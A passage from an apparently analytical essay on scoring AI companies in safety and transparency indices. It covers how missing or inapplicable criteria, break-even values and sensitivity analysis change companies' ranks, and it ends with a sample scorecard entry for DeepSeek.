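| OpenAI | 42.3, second | 42.4, third |
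| xAI | 47.1, third | 38.5, second |
| Z.ai | 54.5, fourth | 50.3, fourth |
| Alibaba | 56.3, fifth | 56.3, seventh |
| Google DeepMind | 57.7, sixth | 55.6, sixth |
| DeepSeek | 60.2, seventh | 54.1, fifth |
| Mistral | 69.3, eighth | 64.9, eighth |

On the five tests that all eight companies took, Alibaba did worse than both Google and DeepSeek. It finishes ahead of them in the published table only because their averages include a test on which they scored 68.0 and 90.9.

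The break-even values show how Alibaba's rank would depend on its score on the sixth test. It would be fourth with a score below 45.5, fifth between 45.5 and 64.5, sixth between 64.5 and 79.8, and seventh above that. With Anthropic's score of 44.5 or OpenAI's 41.5, Alibaba would be fourth. It would be sixth with Google's or Z.ai's score, and seventh with xAI's, DeepSeek's or Mistral's. None of these seven scores would put it fifth, its rank under the published average.

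The Institute lists stronger-than-expected benchmark performance among Alibaba's progress highlights. Alibaba's rank on the CAIS tests does not support this, although its results on other benchmark collections do, including an average of 0.98 on HELM Safety, the highest of the eight companies.

The HELM Safety table has a similar problem with Google's average. It reports 0.00 for Google's model on BBQ, a test of social bias that HELM marks by exact match, and between 0.75 and 0.94 on the other four tests. The average of all five is 0.70, but the table gives 0.87, which is the average of the other four. For each of the other seven companies, the reported average is within 0.01 of the average of all five tests. A real zero is unlikely, because BBQ is multiple choice and even guessing would get some answers right. The model may have answered in a form that the marking software did not recognise,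 or the test may not have run properly.

If the 0.00 on social bias were a real score, Google would drop from a tie with xAI for fourth place to seventh. If the result is missing, leaving it out of the average is defensible, but the table should show it as missing, because readers will take 0.00 as the worst possible score.

### Sensitivity analysis

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), is a standard guide to building indices. For such checks, it recommends using two analyses together. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the scores and ranks move when the builder makes other reasonable choices, including which indicators to use, how to fill gaps, and how to weight and combine the results. Sensitivity analysis identifies which of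 those choices causes most of the movement.

Filling Alibaba's empty cell with each of the seven other companies' results is a small uncertainty analysis. A scorer can do the same for a developer with inapplicable criteria by trying many values for the share of disputed points it earns. Developer O from the earlier example has 48 percentage points from the criteria that apply and could gain up to 25 more from the disputed ones. Its rivals C and W have 60% and 50%. If a computer draws O's share of the disputed points at random between none and all, O comes first in about 52% of draws, second in 40% and third in 8%.

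Those percentages assume that every value is equally likely, which nobody has reason to believe. A developer with only a reporting channel will get less than half marks on most scales, so a scorer might draw only from 0 to 0.5. O would then come first in only 4% of draws. It's better to publish the break-even values beside the percentages, because readers can use the break-even values with any assumption. The percentages describe the scorer's uncertainty about how to mark O, not the probability that O is safer than C.

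To find which choice matters most, the scorer changes one at a time. For DeepSeek in the transparency index, the unresolved mark on enforcement changes the total with exclusion by about one percentage point. Lengthening the list of exclusions from seven criteria to nine changes that total by 0.7 or 0.8 points, and lengthening it to 24 changes the total by about 8 if DeepSeek earned nothing on the seven. Giving full credit instead of zero on the seven changes the total by exactly 7. The scorer should therefore spend most of the effort on justifying the list and how the criteria on it are scored, and much less on the disputed mark.

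Changing choices one at a time misses any interactions between them. The unresolved mark hardly matters when seven criteria are excluded, but when nine are excluded it decides whether DeepSeek ranks above or below OpenAI. When there are only a few choices, a scorer can calculate every combination. Two possible sets of criteria, three treatments and two possible marks give twelve totals, which fit on one page.

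### What to publish with the scores

A scorecard can let readers judge its treatment of inapplicable criteria if the team that runs it does the following.

1. Fix the rule before scoring. It should name the hosting-dependent criteria, say when each applies, choose the main treatment, and set any minimum number of criteria that a company must have marks on. Wan and colleagues sent their indicators to outside reviewers in March and April 2025 and began scoring in July. They could have put a rule for inapplicable criteria through the same review, before anybody knew whom it would help.

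2. Write any exception into the criterion it affects. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* prints a note beside each indicator on how to earn the point. For the indicator on people who create training data, the note says that a developer earns the point if it discloses that it isn't aware of their pay and conditions. Companies and scorers then read the same exception in the place where they need it.

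3. List every excluded criterion with the reason and the evidence. The DeepSeek report gives the company's disclosure, its source and the scorers' reasoning for each mark. On web crawling, for example, it records that somebody asked for the crawler's name on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and got no reply. Even so, the record has gaps. DeepSeek earned both points for explaining how and why it filters its training data, but the space for the source reads "Not disclosed", so a reader can't easily trace the passage that earned them.

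4. Publish the total under zero, exclusion, full credit and substitute criteria, in numbers as well as letters. Readers can then see a difference like OpenAI's 0.02. The Institute could ask each reviewer how they treated a criterion that didn't fit a company and publish the count, such as "three disregarded it and four marked the company down". Nobody would learn who chose what.

5. Give each company's place as a range, with the break-even value against its nearest rivals. In the CAIS table, Alibaba would be "fourth to seventh", which describes the evidence much better than "fifth". Companies whose ranges overlap may still have a clear order, because the same choice can move both of them. The scorer should check the pair under each option before calling it a tie.

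6. Let developers contest the facts before publication. Wan and colleagues gave each company a week for an initial response, continued the discussion by email and in meetings, and sent the final report back for a last check. A developer should be able to show, for example, that a service the scorer relied on has closed. It shouldn't be able to reopen the rule itself at this stage, since by then it knows which rule would suit it.

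Companies that don't reply need extra care, because the scorer alone decides whether a blank cell means the company disclosed nothing or the search was incomplete. Wan and colleagues searched for information about six such companies by hand and also with an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found more than the people did on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the people found more on eight. Some of what the agent returned was irrelevant, so people still had to check it. A scorer using either method alone would have marked some disclosed information as undisclosed.

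The scorers should also declare any ties to the companies, since deciding which criteria apply requires judgement. Wan and colleagues report that one of them took a job at Google in October 2025. They say that the scores were already final and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

### A sample entry

The entry below applies this checklist to DeepSeek's place in the 2025 transparency index, using the seven criteria and the totals calculated above.

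| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Release | Public weights, plus DeepSeek's own app and API |
| Disputed criteria | Theft prevention; amount, purposes and countries of usage; misuse incidents; process and frequency of policy enforcement |
| Status | Usage, misuse and enforcement do not apply to downloaded copies but do apply to the app and API. Theft prevention applies until release |
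| Reason | Anyone can run the published weights without an account, and DeepSeek does not receive their requests |
| Points earned on the seven | 0 or 1 |
| Main total | 32 of 100. The seven criteria stay in, because DeepSeek could have answered for its own services and for the period before release |
| Total with zero | 31–32% |
| Total with exclusion | 33.3–34.4% |
| Total with full credit | 38–39% |
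| Total with substitute criteria | Not scored |
| Break-even value against OpenAI | 3 of the 7 points if DeepSeek now has none of them, 4 if it has one |
| Place | Eighth of 13 on the main total; between sixth and eighth across the options, counting ties |
| Date of the rule | After publication of the index, so the entry tests the ranking and does not replace it |
| Question for DeepSeek | Which disclosure earned the third point on acceptable use? |
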